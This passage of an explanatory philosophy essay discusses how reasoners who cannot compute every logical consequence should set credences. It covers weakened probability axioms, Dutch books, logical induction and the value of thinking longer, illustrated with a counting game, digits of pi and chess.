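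Christensen compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which even Garry Kasparov can't play but which is still an ideal. Dogramaci replies that a chess player has to move when it is her turn, but a believer can leave a question open.

This helps the player at 10 less than it helps people who ignore theorems, because she has to move and wants to know which move wins. To find out, she ought to take an interest in what happens if she leaves 18, 15 or 12, and each link between these totals is easy. If she must believe every simple consequence of what she knows about them, then once she knows that leaving 18 wins, she must also believe that leaving 15 wins, and then that leaving 12 does. The argument from simple steps therefore applies again when she cares about the subject.

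Dogramaci thinks that the basic norms of rationality concern how people revise their beliefs over time. His view suggests that when the player has concluded that leaving 18 wins and is considering 15, she ought to take the next step, but she need not already have taken the steps after it. If she runs out of time, she can lack the answer without having broken any norm.

### What an unreachable ideal can still do

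An ideal can be useful for evaluating people even if nobody reaches it. Christensen remarks that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". Tablebases showed what perfect play in chess would have been, so Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan could count blunders without having to blame the players for them.

Smithies imagines someone with a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that she can't tell which are which. An omniscient person would give credence 1 to each theorem and 0 to each negation, but that doesn't mean she should make confident guesses to get close to those credences. Suppose she gives 0.9 to the sentences she guesses are theorems and 0.1 to the others, and is right half the time. Half her credences are then off by 0.1 and half by 0.9, so the average squared error is 0.41. If she gives 0.5 to every sentence, it is only 0.25. Smithies concludes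 that a person comes closer to the ideal by reasoning better, not by guessing credences that happen to match an omniscient person's.

The best available action can also differ greatly from the ideal one. Smithies uses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, he would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with the racquet, so he should leave the court at once. Similarly, a perfect chess player might sacrifice a queen to win in twelve moves, but someone who can't calculate the moves that follow should usually keep the queen.

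### Why probability theory requires certainty

If the player at 10 should neither believe nor deny that adding 2 wins, one might expect her to have some credence between 0 and 1. Standard probability theory does not allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how to assign probabilities to sentences. The usual axioms are:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
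- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If logic rules out that A and B are both true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Dropping the second axiom would not be enough. Suppose that A entails B. Then B is true either along with A or without it, and these cases exclude each other, so

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A).

A person must therefore be at least as confident in each consequence of a claim as in the claim itself. The rules of the game of 21 and the total of 10 entail that adding 2 is a winning move. If the player is certain of both the rules and the total, her credence that adding 2 is a winning move must be 1.

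### A digit that nobody has computed

Computers have calculated trillions of digits of π, but the 10^100th is far beyond their reach. Someone who doesn't know this digit would naturally give each of the ten possible values a credence of 0.1. Their credence would then be 0.1 that the digit is 7, 0.9 that it is not 7, 0.2 that it is 7 or 9, and 0.5 that it is odd. These credences are consistent with one another, but they violate the rules of probability if the person is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and the definition of π. The digit follows from those axioms and that definition, so one value should get credence 1 and the others 0.

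*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) begins with a remark by the statistician L. J. Savage. Savage observed that someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π could obey the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet could win.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Suppose a woman has a credence of 10% that the digit is 7 and will buy or sell tickets at prices that match her credences. She will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If it is 7, her loss of 90 cents was logically certain from the start, but nobody could have arranged it deliberately without knowing the digit.

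Now suppose she gives a probability of 0.1 to each value but 0.7 to the digit being odd. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket on "odd" for 70 cents and buy tickets from her on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for 10 cents each. Any winnings from her ticket go to paying out on the ones she sold, so she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is. The bookmaker needs to know only which digits are odd. She could easily have avoided this mistake, whereas her uncertainty about the digit is reasonable.

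### Rules for people without a proof

Hacking proposed weakening the probability axioms so that a person must give credence 1 to a logical truth only if she knows that it is one, and must add the credences of alternatives only if she knows that they exclude each other. Dogramaci replaces "knows" with "is in a position to know", since otherwise people could escape the requirements by refusing to believe things. He also applies the rules only to claims that a person has considered or ought to have considered. When she gets a proof, she should revise her credence because of it.

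On this view, credences can change without new observations. The statistician I. J. Good discussed the problem in 1950 and later used probabilities that change through thinking alone in his work on computer chess. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between learning by observation and learning by thought with a computer whose program we know. We can work out its output by thought alone if it depends on whether a certain digit of π is even, but not if it depends on a coin toss we didn't see.

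In 2004, Haim Gaifman suggested another way to weaken the axioms, with what he called "locally coherent views". These inspired Elga and Rayo's requirement that a person's credences respect the logical connections among the sentences she is attending to, rather than among all sentences.

These proposals allow many different sets of credences. A person who knows that the digit has exactly one value should have credences that add up to 1, but they could meet that requirement by assigning 0.91 to 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits. Garrabrant and colleagues complain that relaxing the axioms until someone finds a proof doesn't determine which credences to have in the meantime. They think a reasoner who knows nothing else relevant should base their credence in a claim on how often similar claims are true.

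The player at 10 can do this. She can work out which moves win at the five totals from 16 to 20 by looking three plies ahead. Adding 2 wins at 16 and 19, adding 1 wins at 17 and 20, and neither wins at 18. Adding 2 wins at two of the five totals, so 0.4 would be a sensible first credence that adding 2 wins at 10. If she notices that the answers repeat every three totals, she should extend the pattern down to 10 and become much more confident, even before proving it.

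### Prices that no feasible strategy can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard that rewards noticing such patterns. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market:

1. A program slowly proves theorems and adds them to a list, day after day.
2. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
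3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader follows a strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time.
4. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible gains grow without limit while the possible losses stay limited. What counts as possible depends on what the program has proved so far.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a feasible strategy can exploit it. This is a weaker requirement than the Dutch book test, because the reasoner can lose a bet to a bookmaker who happens to know a remote digit of π and still pass, unless some feasible strategy could keep finding such digits.

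Suppose a reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents forever as n increased. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sold a share each time would gain 5 cents on average. By limiting how much was at stake at any time, the trader could make unlimited profits with limited risk. A logical inductor must therefore bring its prices close to 10 cents, provided no efficient method predicts the digits better. Similarly, if its price for some sentence kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle.

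Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, proved that a computer program can meet this standard. They list twelve things that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten follow. For example, a logical inductor's prices obey the laws of probability in the limit, and never settle at 0 or 1 for a sentence that the program can neither prove nor refute. Its prices also come to reflect connections between claims before it can check the claims themselves. If a computation can't output both 0 and 1, the inductor's prices for the two outputs should come to add up to at most $1, even while it can't tell which is right.

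Logical induction is the most complete account so far of how to be uncertain about logic, but it is a poor guide for someone with limited time. Its guarantees concern the long run, and the program may take an extremely long time to become accurate. A logical inductor could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the standard, because no trader can make unlimited profits in a million days. The standard therefore does not imply that anyone should assign a probability of 0.1 to a particular digit today. Garrabrant and colleagues call their program impractical and note that it doesn't choose which questions to work on.

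### Is it worth thinking for longer?

Elga and Rayo try to account for the decision to look up an answer. In one of their examples, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note nearby. Watson should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory assumes he is already certain of the answer, which would make looking a waste of effort.

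Elga and Rayo let each belief state in a person's access table leave some logical facts uncertain. They treat attending to something as an action like any other, so a person should next attend to whatever has the highest expected utility according to the credences that guide her in her current situation.

In another example, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence has three parts, all of which must be true:

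- It is sunny but not windy, or it is sunny.
- It is not both windy and sunny.
- It is both sunny and windy, or it is windy.

Suppose that at first glance Watson gives the sentence a credence of 0.25. If he bets at once, he expects to gain 0.25 × £100 − £5 = £20. If he expects thinking to settle whether the sentence is true, he can plan to think first and bet only if it is, which gives an expected gain of 0.25 × £95 = £23.75. Thinking is therefore worth at most the difference, £3.75, to him.

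He must also choose what to think about. He could look at a part of the sentence he hasn't considered, go back to one he has, or enjoy a childhood memory. If he cares about the money and expects to learn something only from a new part, he should look at a new part. He sees that the first part is true exactly when it is sunny, and the last exactly when it is windy. The second part rules out its being both sunny and windy, so the sentence is a contradiction and he declines the bet.

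A chess player with a clock faces the same kind of choice. Suppose that she can always take a draw but suspects that there is a win. If she moves at once, her chance of finding it is 0.2. Five more minutes would raise this to 0.5. A win is worth half a point more than a draw, so the extra thought gains her

(0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.15 points.

Having less time for later moves loses her 0.1 points on average, so thinking leaves her 0.05 points ahead, and she should do it. If another five minutes would raise her chance only from 0.5 to 0.6, she would gain 0.05 points and lose at least 0.1, so she should then stop. If she misses a win she would have found with ten more minutes, she has still managed her time well.

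Estimating these numbers also takes time, and so does deciding whether to estimate them. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress, and they accept that at some point a person must simply choose. They also don't expect Watson to do the calculation himself. A theorist uses their rule to judge Watson's choices from outside, and Watson can meet that standard through habit or good judgment.

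The rule also helps identify what, if anything, someone is to blame for when she misses a consequence. A player at 16 may have ten seconds and know that a little thought usually helps. If she adds 1 without thinking, she is to blame for not thinking, even if she did not yet believe that adding 2 wins. A beginner at 10 may never have suspected that anyone could solve the game. She has little reason to expect another five minutes of thought to help, so it is hard to blame her even for not trying.
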